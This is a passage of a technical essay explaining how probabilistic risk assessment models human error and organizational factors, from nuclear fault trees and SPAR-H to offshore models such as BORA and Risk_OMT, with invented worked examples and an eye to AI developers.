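# Organizational and human factors in probabilistic risk assessment, and their use for AI developers

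## How a risk assessment represents people and organizations

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for calculating how likely a technical system is to have an accident and how much harm the accident would do. An analyst lists the ways the system could fail, traces each one back to small failures of equipment and people, and combines the probabilities of those small failures into an estimate for the whole system. The method matured in nuclear power, and engineers have since applied it or similar methods to chemical plants, offshore platforms, ships and construction sites. From the early 1990s, some of them tried to make the probabilities depend on organizational factors, such as how well staff are trained, how tired they are, and how seriously managers take safety. Whether this could also work for AI developers is a newer question, although *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced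 AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) has already proposed using the standard tools of PRA for AI.

### Event trees and fault trees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used PRA since the 1970s. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) defines risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) traces these questions to a 1981 article by John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan.

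A hypothetical small chemical plant has one tank, in which a reaction gives off heat that cooling water carries away. The water supply fails once in ten years on average (all figures for this plant are invented). Three safeguards can then keep the tank from bursting. First, an operator hears an alarm and opens a valve to a backup water supply. If that fails, an automatic trip stops the feed of chemicals. If the trip fails too, a relief valve vents the tank to a safe place.

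An event tree starts from the loss of cooling, the initiating event, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Only one path through the tree ends in a burst tank, the one on which all three safeguards fail. If each of them fails with probability 0.02, the frequency of that path is

0.1 per year × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0000008 per year,

or about once in 1.25 million years.

Analysts derive a figure like 0.02 from a fault tree, which begins with a failed safeguard and works back to its causes. The backup cooling does not start if the alarm stays silent, the operator fails to respond, or the backup valve sticks. The alarm stays silent only if both of its sensors fail. If each sensor fails with probability 0.05, the probability that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Adding 0.01 for the operator and 0.0075 for the valve gives a total of 0.02. The exact figure is slightly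 lower because two causes can occur together. The sensor failures, the operator's failure to respond and the stuck valve are basic events, the smallest failures to which analysts assign probabilities.

A real assessment repeats this for many initiating events and then estimates the consequences. Nuclear analysts first assess damage to the reactor core, then the release of radioactive material, and then the harm to health and property. Uncertainty grows at each stage, and the analysts report a distribution of values for each outcome.

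Every multiplication in the example assumes that the events are independent. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02, for instance, is right only if the failure of one safeguard doesn't change the chance that the next one fails. The general rule is p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A), which *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) calls essential to all such computations. Earthquakes and floods violate the independence assumption because they strike every component at once, and a badly run maintenance department can violate it too.

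### Human error as a probability with multipliers

The operator's 0.01 is a human error probability, and the branch of PRA that supplies such figures is human reliability analysis. Its usual recipe starts from a nominal error probability for the type of task and adjusts it for the conditions in which people work. SPAR-H, a method that the NRC published in 2005, is typical. The analyst first classifies a task as diagnosis or action, each with its own nominal probability. The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, experience and training, complexity, ergonomics, procedures, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating corresponds to a multiplier, and

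human error probability = nominal probability × factor 1 × factor 2 × … × factor 8.

*Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) reviews this formula and its alternatives for the NRC. The formula can produce a value above 1, which cannot be a probability. For illustration, a nominal probability of 0.01 with multipliers of 5 for stress, 5 for poor fitness for duty and 10 for poor training gives 2.5. The SPAR-H worksheets contain an adjustment factor for such cases.

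There is no strong reason to multiply in the first place. When Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight specialists, most of them developers of such methods, they generally put the form of their equations down to historical convention. Experiments on combined conditions, such as heat together with noise, point on the whole towards adding the effects, though most of those experiments covered only one or two factors. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer NRC method, does add most of them. For each way in which a person's thinking can fail, it uses

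human error probability = [1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)] × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] ÷ R.

The P terms are error probabilities for up to three basic conditions (missing or unreliable information, a complex task, an unfamiliar scenario), the w terms are weights for up to seventeen others, and R allows for recovery from the error. With a single P of 0.01, the same three weights of 5, 5 and 10, and no allowance for recovery, the error probability is 0.01 × (1 + 4 + 4 + 9) = 0.18. Depending on the formula, then, a tired, stressed and badly trained operator is predicted to fail about one time in five or practically always, and the evidence for choosing between the formulas is thin.

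Most of the methods also treat the factors as independent of one another. All but one of the developers who discussed the point thought the factors probably do interact.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network lets the analyst replace the formula with a separate probability for each combination of conditions. It is a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows. An arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the state of the first. In the small plant, one node could stand for the operator's training (good with probability 0.9, otherwise poor) and another for fatigue (rested with probability 0.8, otherwise tired). Both have arrows to a third node, the missed alarm, which needs a conditional probability table. The table gives the chance of a missed alarm for every combination of training and fatigue.

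| Training | Operator | How often the combination occurs | Probability of a missed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Rested | 0.72 | 0.005 |
| Good | Tired | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Poor | Rested | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Poor | Tired | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 0.0036 + 0.0018 + 0.0016 + 0.0030 = 0.01, the figure in the fault tree. In this table, fatigue alone doubles the error probability and poor training alone quadruples it, but the two together raise it thirtyfold. Multiplying the separate effects would give an eightfold increase, and adding them would give a fivefold increase.

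An analyst can also use the network to reason from an outcome back to its likely causes, much as an investigator does after an incident. The two rows with a tired operator account for 0.0048 of the 0.01 probability of a missed alarm, so if the operator misses an alarm, the probability that the operator was tired rises from 0.2 to 0.48.

Bayesian networks are flexible, but they can require many probabilities. A node with five arrows pointing to it, each from a variable with three states, needs a table of 243 rows, all of which someone has to fill in. In *Toward Monitoring Organizational Safety Indicators by Integrating Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Pence, Mohaghegh and colleagues (2014) describe a technique that joins Bayesian networks to event and fault trees. They also concede that, apart from climate surveys, there are few reliable measurements of organizations to put into such a model.

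### One organization behind three safeguards

An analyst could adjust every human error probability in the plant for training and fatigue and still badly misjudge the chance of a burst tank, because each adjustment applies to only one task. The same company trains the operator, maintains the automatic trip and inspects the relief valve, and if it does one of these jobs badly, it probably does the others badly too.

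Suppose the organization is good with probability 0.8 and poor with probability 0.2. Each of the three safeguards fails with probability 0.02 in a good organization, as before, and with probability 0.3 in a poor one. Within either kind of organization, the failures are independent.

| | Good organization | Poor organization | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this state | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
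| One particular safeguard fails | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.076 |
| All three safeguards fail | 0.000008 | 0.027 | 0.0054 |

An analyst who knows only the average failure probability, 0.076, and treats the safeguards as independent will calculate 0.076 × 0.076 × 0.076 = 0.00044. The correct figure is 0.0054, twelve times higher. If cooling is lost once in ten years, the tank bursts about once in 1,850 years, rather than the once in 23,000 years the analyst would predict. Nearly all of the risk comes from the one case in five in which the organization is poor.

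Better failure statistics would not correct the error, because an average failure rate does not show that the failures occur together. Ghosh and Apostolakis (2005), in *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, point out that failure rates from operating experience already include some organizational influence. In the example, the average includes all of it. Long records from many such plants would yield exactly 0.076, and the answer would still be wrong by a factor of twelve.

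By the same arithmetic, a fourth safeguard of the same quality cuts the risk by a factor of a little over three, since the poor organization will neglect it as well. A calculation that treats the safeguards as independent gives a factor of thirteen.

It also makes a single failure informative. Before anything happens, the probability that the organization is poor is 0.2. After one safeguard fails, it is

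(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ 0.076 = 0.79,

and the chance that the next safeguard fails rises from 0.076 to 0.24. A safeguard that works tells the analyst much less, and lowers the probability of a poor organization only to 0.15.

The size of this error at a real plant depends on how much good and poor organizations differ. If safeguards in the poor organization fail with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, a calculation that assumes independent failures is too low by a factor of about four. Real organizations also come in more than two kinds, and their departments differ from one another, which weakens the link between safeguard failures.

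Ghosh and Apostolakis describe such a shared failure at a reactor in 1999. The reactor was running at full power while all four of its emergency diesel generators were out of action, because a switch on each was in the wrong position. Analysts have long looked for common causes of failure among identical machines like these, but they typically leave out causes shared by different kinds of equipment. Ghosh and Apostolakis consider that omission the more troubling problem. In one event they cite, there was strong evidence that a weakness in how the plant set its priorities was behind the main failures in both a start-up boiler and a steam dump valve.

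### From the reactor study to the research programme of the 1990s

The idea that small mistakes can combine into a disaster predates methods for calculating how likely that is. In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford works, which ran reactors for the weapons programme, proposed to compute the probability of disaster from a chain of minor malfunctions and errors. The attempt failed within months, according to Bartel partly because the company's statisticians knew too little about reactors and its engineers too little about statistics. The first full-scope PRA, the Reactor Safety Study or WASH-1400, came out in October 1975, after years of work by a team of more than fifty people under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

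*Human Factors Research and Nuclear Safety* (National Research Council, 1988) described two nuclear accidents, the Browns Ferry fire of 1975 and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island four years later, as clear signals that the industry was neglecting human factors. By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had begun to fund research on management. *Organizational Analysis and Safety for Utilities with Nuclear Power Plants* (Osborn, Olson and colleagues, 1983) used the general literature on organizations to build a model linking organizational factors to plant safety. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 brought the term "safety culture" into wide use, and in 1988 the National Research Council's panel urged the NRC to give organizational research priority.

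Haber, O'Brien and colleagues (1991) at Brookhaven National Laboratory developed a method for the NRC to measure organizational factors, with the aim of using the results in PRA. Their report, *Influence of Organizational Factors on Performance Reliability*, identified more than twenty factors in the areas of control systems, communications, culture, decision making and personnel. The team recommended measuring them with surveys, behavioural checklists, structured interviews and rating scales.

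Two models of the period show how that could work. The omega factor splits a component's failure rate into an inherent part and a part due to the organization. Its developers reviewed ten years of reports on containment spray pumps and traced 75 per cent of the failures to organizational causes such as weak procedures or training. WPAM-II, the second version of the Work Process Analysis Model, starts from the combinations of basic events that would damage the reactor core. The analyst records the work process and team behind each basic event, uses these to assign correlations between events (0.5 for two dissimilar human actions, 0.1 for a human action and a hardware fault), and recalculates the probability of each combination. In a case study with preliminary estimates, the frequency of core damage doubled, much less than the factor of twelve for the invented plant. However, the weights in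 WPAM-II came from expert judgement, and nobody could check the result against accidents.

The NRC never built the Brookhaven measures into its oversight. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), a blog essay on the work of the NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock, lists the reasons: the assessments were expensive, they intruded on how companies ran their business, plant operators fought them, and researchers had trouble finding correlations between the factors and plants' safety records. The agency settled for a new oversight process that relied on quantitative performance indicators. Wellock suggests in the summary of *Social Scientists in an Adversarial Environment* (2021) that perhaps no nuclear regulator has supported such research so strongly or applied it so cautiously.

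The essay blames the NRC's insistence on numbers and argues that a regulator can judge an organization without them. That may be right for inspections, but it does not help an analyst who needs a probability for a fault tree. For that purpose, the missing correlations were the most serious of the four problems.

In 2002 inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the carbon steel of the reactor vessel's head in one place, down to a thin stainless steel liner. Warning signs, including clogged air filters, had appeared in several systems over the years, but no one had connected them. In its own investigation, the company identified a weak focus on safety as a root cause and noted that bonuses for senior staff rewarded production more than safety.

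There are now many counts of how often organizational problems contribute to accidents. Pence and colleagues cite figures from the International Atomic Energy Agency that attribute 80 per cent of significant events at nuclear plants to human error, and 70 per cent of those errors to organizational weaknesses. But a PRA needs an estimate of how much more often safeguards fail in a weak organization than in a strong one. Counting causes after accidents cannot provide this without data on how common the same weaknesses are at plants where nothing went wrong. Three years after Davis-Besse, Ghosh and Apostolakis found no consensus on how to include organizational factors in a PRA and thought it unclear whether anyone could do so successfully. Engineers in the process and offshore industries had meanwhile developed scoring systems that use an audit of a site's management to adjust its estimated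 failure rates.

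## Management quality in process safety and offshore models

### Audit scores as multipliers

Most risk assessments of chemical sites in the 1980s took their failure rates from generic data averaged over a limited number of power stations and large chemical plants. A well-run site and a badly run one with the same pipes and tanks therefore got the same estimate. The simplest remedy is to multiply the generic rate by a factor for management quality.

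In the MANAGER audit method, assessors ask questions in twelve areas, including written procedures, maintenance and training, and turn the answers into a management factor. An average site gets 1, a completely good one 0.1 and a completely bad one 100. Williams and Hurst (1992) explain in *A Comparative Study of the Management Effectiveness* that this range was based on failure frequencies for many kinds of pipe and vessel, which varied by a factor of about 1,000, and on an earlier review, which had concluded that better safety management might have prevented or caught over 80 per cent of such failures. The scale covers all of that variation, as if none of it came from differences in materials, temperature or age. The fifty or so audits done by then had produced scores only between 0.5 and 8.

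Williams and Hurst tried the method on two companies that stored chlorine and sulphur dioxide in practically identical plant. They scored both before seeing any accident records and arrived at factors of 0.9 and 1.7, so they predicted that one company would be about twice as safe as the other. The companies then handed over their injury rates, and Williams and Hurst concluded that the prediction was right. But in their own figures the ratio was only about 1.4 in each of the three periods. In 1986–87, for example, the companies had 8.7 and 12.5 reportable injuries per 1,000 employees. A method with no predictive power would also have ranked two companies correctly half the time, and injuries at work are a poor guide to the chance of a large chlorine release.

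The American Petroleum Institute's standard for risk-based inspection, API 581, has a rule of the same kind. An audit of the site's management yields a score from 0 to 100 per cent, and

management factor = 10^(1 − 0.02 × score)

multiplies the generic failure frequency of the equipment on the site. A score of 50 gives 1, a perfect score gives 0.1 and a score of zero gives 10. The worst possible management therefore makes a leak ten times as likely as average under API 581, and a hundred times under MANAGER.

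Both rules scale the frequency of equipment failures. In the small chemical plant of the previous section, doubling the frequency of cooling failures doubles how often the tank bursts. But if bad management also doubled the failure probability of each of the three safeguards, the tank would burst sixteen times as often. A multiplier on equipment failures alone leaves out most of that increase.

### From management to decisions to equipment

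A single multiplier also does not show what a particular reform would achieve. David Embrey's 1992 MACHINE model instead arranged the influences in a hierarchy. Company policies, such as those on staffing and risk management, affect working conditions such as training, procedures and the balance between production and safety, which in turn affect the rates of human error and equipment failure. A later European project, described in Anderson's *European State-of-the-Art Research*, linked a site's management system to the initiating events of accidents there, and the researchers tried their model at one major hazard site.

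Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996), in *The SAM Framework*, gave the hierarchy a probabilistic form. SAM stands for system, actions and management. The analyst starts with an ordinary PRA of the physical system, adds the decisions and actions that change the probabilities in it, and then adds the features of management that change the probabilities of those decisions and actions. For a given style of management M,

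p(accident given M) = sum over all actions A of p(accident given A) × p(A given M).

*Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, from the National Academies Press, illustrates the three levels with a ship that loses propulsion and drifts aground. The PRA of the system covers the loss of propulsion, control of the drift, the grounding and the oil spill. Maintenance quality and crew skill form the level of actions. The level above contains the budget and schedule, which limit maintenance, and the company's personnel policy, which determines whom it hires.

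The following example uses invented figures. Suppose a ship loses propulsion near the coast with probability 0.01 a year if maintenance is good and 0.03 if it is poor. After losing propulsion, it goes aground with probability 0.05 under a skilled crew and 0.2 under an unskilled one. In a company that spends generously on maintenance and hiring, the probability of poor maintenance is 0.1 and the probability of an unskilled crew is also 0.1. Its ship therefore loses propulsion with probability 0.012 a year and then goes aground with probability 0.065, so the yearly probability of grounding is 0.012 × 0.065 = 0.00078. In a company that cuts spending on both, the probabilities are 0.5 for poor maintenance and 0.4 for an unskilled crew, and the yearly probability of grounding is 0.02 × 0.11 = 0.0022, nearly three times as high. The analyst can also change one factor at a time: restoring either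 the maintenance budget or the hiring standard alone would cut the second company's risk by about 40 per cent.

The method assumes that management affects accidents only through the actions in the model. It also needs the probabilities of each action under each style of management, and these are the hardest numbers to find.

The best-known application concerns Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform that burned in July 1988, killing 167 people. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, one of two parallel pumps for condensate (liquid separated from the gas) tripped at about 21.45. The crew switched to the other pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its relief valve, and gas alarms went off shortly afterwards. In SAM, the leak belongs to the system level, the restart of the pump to the action level, and the failure of the permit system to alert the crew to the missing valve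 to the management level. Paté-Cornell's *Learning from the Piper Alpha accident* traces most of the errors behind the fire to the organization's structure, procedures and culture. A related paper, *Risk analysis and risk management for offshore platforms*, uses the same model to list possible remedies, from extra redundancy to a change in maintenance procedures. Paté-Cornell and Murphy also drew on studies of the space shuttle's heat shield and of risks to patients under anaesthesia.

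Including management errors in a risk model can change which remedy looks best. In *Management Errors and System Reliability*, Paté-Cornell and Bea (1992) linked the failure of offshore platforms to errors in design, construction and operation. They found that better design review would add more safety per dollar than a stronger structure.

The framework document from the National Academies Press uses SAM to criticize the common shortcut of dividing risk between human error and technical failure. A risk study of oil shipping in Alaska's Prince William Sound, for example, assumed that human error caused 80 per cent of the risk and technical failure the other 20. An analyst who traces failures back far enough can connect nearly all of them to somebody's decision, so the share attributed to human error depends on where the tracing stops, as well as on the system and the type of accident. Such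 a division may also count a maintenance error twice, as a human error and as the technical failure it caused.

### ORIM, BORA and the leaking flange

Norwegian researchers built a series of models to help offshore companies make operating decisions. The companies had long used PRA to design platforms, but its results described a typical platform and were of little help in running a particular one. *On the use of the hybrid causal logic method* (Røed, Mosleh and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a company deciding, before an annual shutdown, whether to extend the schedule to relieve time pressure or keep it tight and send experienced people.

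Vatn (2025), in *PK8200*, a course text at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, tells the history. An early method, ORIM, kept the existing PRA of a platform and updated its most important parameters every three months, where a full revision typically came every five years. The analyst collected indicators, such as the number of staff with a certain certificate, combined them into scores for factors such as competence, and adjusted each parameter by

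λ = λ₀ × exp(b₀ + b₁F₁ + b₂F₂ + …).

Here λ₀ is the industry average, the F terms are the scores and the b terms are coefficients to be estimated. The companies never adopted ORIM. According to Vatn, one of its weaknesses was that it did not model why things fail. In a PRA of a platform, the frequency of gas leaks is typically one number from a generic database, and ORIM could only raise or lower it.

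Its successor BORA (barrier and operational risk analysis) replaced the number with a model of the work that causes leaks. Reviews of real leaks had shown that many began with maintenance. One BORA case, which Røed and colleagues reuse, starts with a technician who fits a flange incorrectly after an inspection. Three safeguards can catch the mistake before the gas comes back on: the technician's own check, a check by a third party and a leak test. The fault tree for each safeguard includes the possibilities that the programme never called for the check, that nobody did it, and that someone did it but missed the fault.

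BORA then adjusts the probability of each basic event for the state of the organization. An audit grades every relevant factor from A (the best) to F (unacceptable), and each grade corresponds to a multiplier. Grade C means average conditions and has a multiplier of 1. By default, A has a multiplier of 0.1 and F has a multiplier of 10, with linear interpolation between these three values for the other grades. The analyst multiplies the event's usual probability by the weighted average of the factors' multipliers.

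Suppose time pressure has weight 0.5 and grade C, training has weight 0.3 and grade E, and documentation has weight 0.2 and grade B. The multipliers for these grades are 1, 7 and 0.55, so the weighted average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 2.71. A check that fails once in a hundred times under average conditions would then fail about 2.7 times in a hundred.

BORA had two limitations that later models were designed to remove. It treated the grades as exact, and it put all factors on one level, although a manager's decisions influence both time pressure and training. It also did not carry the revised leak frequency through to the platform's total risk.

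Røed and colleagues proposed putting the factors into a Bayesian network joined to the event and fault trees, using hybrid causal logic, which Mosleh and other researchers had developed with aviation as their main case. Each factor appears in the network once, with arrows to every basic event it affects. In the flange case, time pressure affects several of the checks, and the algorithm accounts for this when it combines their failure probabilities. This addresses the problem of three safeguards depending on one organization, but only for factors whose state is uncertain. In the basic procedure, analysts give each factor they assess a single grade. Once they enter a D for time pressure as known, the model does not raise the probability that the leak test fails when the technician's check has failed. But if the D should have been an F, every affected check is more likely to fail than the model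 assumes.

The drawback of the network is that its tables are large. In this model, the quality of a leak test depends on four other factors, and all five have six grades, so the table has 7,776 entries. Røed and colleagues fill it using a formula that needs only a weight for each factor and one number for how closely test quality follows the factors.

### Risk_OMT: from grades to probabilities

Risk_OMT, the successor to BORA, treats an audit grade as evidence about an organization and allows for error in the grade. Vatn (2011) sets out the calculation in *Risk_OMT*.

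The fault trees describe maintenance work and the checks on it. They divide task failures into omissions, where nobody does the task, and failures of execution, which are mistakes, slips and lapses, or violations of procedure. Each type of execution failure has its own set of organizational factors, but omissions still had none as of 2025. This is a serious gap in a model of management, because the probability that a leak test is skipped is the same for a careless organization as for a careful one.

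The factors are on two levels. Level one contains working conditions, such as time pressure and technical documentation, and only these factors directly affect the basic events. Level two contains competence, information, technical, task and general management. Each level-one factor depends on exactly one level-two factor. Time pressure, for instance, depends on task management.

To calculate with the grades, the model divides the interval from 0 to 1 into six equal parts and puts each grade in the middle of its part. A becomes 1/12, B 3/12, C 5/12, and so on up to 11/12 for F. The weighted sum of these values, r, determines the probability q of the basic event:

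q = q_L × (q_H ÷ q_L)^r.

Here q_L is the lowest probability the event could have, under the best practice in the industry, and q_H is the highest, under unacceptable practice. With q_L = 0.001 and q_H = 0.1, the grades from the example above give

r = 0.5 × 5/12 + 0.3 × 9/12 + 0.2 × 3/12 = 0.483

and q = 0.001 × 100^0.483 = 0.0093. If all three factors had grade C, r would be 5/12 and q would be 0.0068. The organization's grades thus raise the error probability by a factor of 1.36, about half the factor of 2.71 from BORA. The two models agree that an F makes an error ten times as likely as a C:

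| Grade | Value in Risk_OMT | Multiplier in BORA | Multiplier in Risk_OMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.58 | 4 | 2.2 |
| E | 0.75 | 7 | 4.6 |
| F | 0.92 | 10 | 10 |

BORA and Risk_OMT differ mostly in how they combine several factors. BORA averages the multipliers, so one bad factor dominates the result. Risk_OMT averages the grades before converting them, so good documentation can offset much of the effect of poor training. Vatn recommends the exponential curve when the range from q_L to q_H is wide, but gives no evidence that errors follow it. The choice of how to combine factors resembles the choice between multiplying and adding them in human reliability analysis, and the data for making it are no better here.

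An analyst who believes that an average organization errs with probability 0.01, the worst with probability 0.1 and the best with probability 0.001 will choose the limits in the example. The curve's formula then gives 0.0068 for an average organization, about a third less than the analyst intended, because grade C lies below the middle of the scale. The 2011 description avoids this by fixing a third point on the curve, at average practice, which the formula in the 2025 text omits.

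The limits affect the result as much as the grades do. Analysts usually set them through error factors, the ratios of the highest and lowest probability to the average. Røed and colleagues give 10 as BORA's default, while Vatn puts typical values in the BORA papers at 3 to 5. With an error factor of 3, the grades in the example raise the error probability by 16 per cent instead of 36. If every grade fell from C to E, errors would become twice as likely with an error factor of 3, and nearly five times as likely with a factor of 10. The same audit can therefore indicate a minor concern or a major one, depending on the error factor chosen before it began.

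Risk_OMT can also make bad conditions reinforce one another. If all the factors in a chosen group are worse than C, the model gives them extra weight, which grows as they approach F. Suppose time pressure and training both have grade E and documentation has grade C, with the same weights as before. Then q is 0.023 without interaction and 0.058 with an interaction weight of 0.5. For very bad grades, q can exceed its supposed maximum. Vatn accepts this as an error on the safe side, since lowering the ordinary weights to prevent it would distort the results for average organizations.

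### Grades as uncertain evidence

An auditor may give a factor the wrong grade, so Risk_OMT gives the true state of each factor a probability distribution and uses the grade to update it. This is a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. Two parameters, a and b, set its shape, and its mean is a ÷ (a + b).

For a factor on level two, the analyst starts from the Jeffreys prior, with a = b = 0.5, which expresses very little knowledge. The model then treats the grade as if it were the result of a series of trials. A grade with value s and error variance V_S counts as

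n = s × (1 − s) ÷ V_S

trials, of which s × n turned out badly. The update adds the bad outcomes to a and the good ones to b.

For a grade of E, with s = 0.75 and a variance of 0.01 (a typical error of 0.1, or a little over half a grade), n is 18.75, a is 0.5 + 14.06 = 14.56, and b is 0.5 + 4.69 = 5.19. The mean is 14.56 ÷ 19.75 = 0.74, just below the grade's value of 0.75. The prior has more influence on extreme grades. An A with the same variance counts as fewer than eight trials, so its mean is 0.13 instead of 0.08.

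The prior for a level-one factor comes from the factor above it. If the management of tasks has the value p, the prior for time pressure has mean p and variance V_P, which is larger the more loosely the two factors are connected. The analyst then updates this prior with the grade for time pressure, as before.

The result depends on the sizes of V_S and V_P, but the analyst cannot estimate them separately from the grades. The spread of the differences between level-one grades and the grades above them, observed on many platforms or over many years, estimates only the sum of the two variances. More data of the same kind would not show whether the grades differ because auditors make errors or because time pressure actually varies under the same management. Vatn acknowledges this and sets V_S to a quarter of V_P by convention, reasoning that the grades probably vary less than the conditions they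 describe.

Suppose the spread indicates a total variance of 0.0125, the management of tasks is known to be at E, and time pressure has received a C. Under the convention, V_P is 0.01 and V_S is 0.0025, and the estimate for time pressure is 0.47, close to the auditor's grade. With the same grades but the shares reversed, the estimate is 0.67, halfway between D and E. If time pressure were the only influence on a basic event with the limits used above, the error probability would be about 0.009 with the first estimate and 0.022 with the second. Vatn prints the two shares the wrong way round in the 2025 text, immediately after stating the convention, so a student who copied the formulas would get the second estimate.

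The convention also gives the upper level little influence. If the management of tasks improves from E to D in the example, the estimate for time pressure moves only from 0.47 to 0.45, because the auditor's C outweighs it. This is a problem for a company that wants to know what better management would achieve. Vatn addresses it by adding the improvement directly to the grades of all the factors below, which assumes that working conditions improve as much as management does.

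Vatn distinguishes between analysts who see a probability as a property of the platform and those who see it as an expression of their own uncertainty. On the second view, he says, the factors are conditions that the analyst takes into account without claiming that they cause errors. Yet one of his reasons for building such models is to quantify the effect of measures to reduce risk. That requires a causal claim, because a factor can be a reliable sign of trouble even if changing it would not reduce risk.

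### What happens when the same people check the work

Ideally, the network of factors and the fault trees would form one large Bayesian network, but the Risk_OMT project found that existing software had neither the memory nor the speed for it. The practical version calculates an average probability for each basic event from the network and passes it to an ordinary fault tree. Vatn warns that this underestimates the risk when one factor affects several events. If the factor's true state is worse than the E in the earlier example, all the tasks that depend on it are more error-prone at the same time, and the averages don't capture this.

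If the factor has the distribution calculated above (mean 0.74) and the basic events depend on nothing else, the true probability that two of them occur together is about 17 per cent higher than the product of their average probabilities. For three events, it is about 55 per cent higher. These errors are far smaller than the factor of twelve in the previous section because the audit has already removed most of the uncertainty about the organization. They grow if audits are less accurate than the model assumes.

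Risk_OMT deals separately with the dependence between a piece of work and the check on it. If planning goes wrong with probability q₁ and the control of the plan fails with probability q₂, the chance that both happen is approximately

q₁ × q₂ + β × (the smaller of q₁ and q₂).

The common-cause factor β starts at 0.05 for most errors and at 0.03 for slips and lapses. Four conditions then raise or lower it: closeness in time (weight 2), whether the same crew does both jobs (3), stress (2) and complexity (1.5). The model multiplies β by these weights in the worst case and divides it by them in the best case.

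With q₁ = q₂ = 0.01, the joint probability would be 0.0001 if the errors were independent. The starting value of β raises it to 0.0006. If the same crew plans the job and checks the plan soon afterwards, with average stress and complexity, β is 0.3 and the joint probability is 0.0031, which is 31 times the figure for independent errors. Giving the check to a different crew lowers it to about 0.0004, a much larger difference than any audit grade made in the earlier examples.

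The size of the effect, however, is a matter of judgement. Vatn cites a literature review that found no consistency in which conditions matter or how much, and chose lower values than those in the literature because the model concerns routine work before a leak, not the response to an emergency. Methods can differ widely. When the same crew performs two actions close together in the same place, SPAR-H, the nuclear method, treats the second failure as certain once the first has happened. Risk_OMT would give the second failure a probability of 0.31.

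The term also covers only the dependence between planning and control of the plan, and between the work and control of the work. The model assumes no such dependence between planning and the work.

### Estimating the weights

Analysts could in principle estimate the weights and limits from data. For each platform, they would need the audit grades for a period, the number of times workers carried out a task and the number of errors they made. Since the logarithm of q is linear in the grades, an ordinary regression would then give the weights, q_L and q_H.

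Because errors are rare, an analyst would need about 20,000 recorded repetitions of the task on each of two platforms to tell an error probability of 0.0068 from one of 0.0093 with reasonable confidence. In the 2011 version of the statistical procedure, the analyst first pulled each platform's error rate so strongly towards the overall average that, with ten equally busy platforms, each one's own record had a weight of only one in eleven. This would have greatly reduced the differences that the regression was supposed to measure. The 2025 version corrects this by taking into account how much error rates vary between platforms.

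Accident reports are easier to obtain, but they are not a substitute without records of the times when nothing went wrong. Vatn compares them to a count of ships that struck reefs, which depends on both how dangerous each reef is (the weight of a factor) and how many reefs there are (its grade).

Without such records, the weights come from experts. Røed and colleagues treat their probabilities as expressions of uncertainty that have no correct values, and conclude that the method can't be validated by comparing its results with true probabilities. They ask instead for broad groups of experts and a process that the people affected can trust. Their conclusion is fair for a single number on a single platform, but a company that applies the model to thirty platforms can count leaks and check whether the platforms with bad scores have more of them. Williams and Hurst attempted this kind of comparison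 with two sites, and a larger one would be compatible with treating probabilities as subjective.

### Use offshore

Adoption has been mixed. Røed and colleagues reported in 2009 that the industry recognized BORA. *Evaluation of the Risk OMT model for maintenance work* (Gran, Bye and colleagues, 2012) assessed BORA's successor, Risk OMT, for work on major process equipment. The team included several of the model's developers and a member from the oil company now called Equinor. Some companies audit the factors regularly, typically every second year, so part of the input already exists.

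But when Vatn described the standard offshore PRA in 2025, it still used a single number for the frequency of gas leaks. It did not model the causes of leaks, so analysts had no causes to link to organizational factors. Vatn also called for more research on how to keep the practical version of Risk_OMT from underestimating risk.

Human reliability analysis has fared better. A Norwegian research project that ran from 2012 to 2016 adapted SPAR-H to the petroleum industry as Petro-HRA, and a new version of the guideline appeared in 2022. Petro-HRA is simpler than Risk_OMT. In Vatn's comparison, its performance shaping factors correspond to level one of Risk_OMT, but none correspond to level two, which represents management.

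## Crews, shipping companies and fatigue in maritime models

The offshore models describe one company and the platforms it runs. A ship's safety also depends on the yard that built it, the ports it calls at and the regulators who write and enforce the rules. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, recommends a procedure called Formal Safety Assessment, in which analysts consider the influence of the ship, its crew, the company and these outside bodies. *A Bayesian Belief Network modelling of organisational factors in risk analysis* (Trucco, Cagno and colleagues, 2008) considers these influences for collisions of high-speed craft, such as fast ferries, in the open sea.

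### From the shipyard to the helmsman

Trucco and colleagues first interviewed people at shipping companies, shipyards and classification societies, the private bodies that inspect and certify ships. They then listed the functions of five actors: the operator, the shipyard, the port, the regulator and the environment, which includes sea state and traffic. The operator's functions include training, manning and planning maintenance. The team described how these functions fit together when everyone follows the rules, then turned the description into a Bayesian network. Six experts in maritime risk filled in the conditional probability tables, giving a minimum and a maximum for each influence and revising their answers over several rounds.

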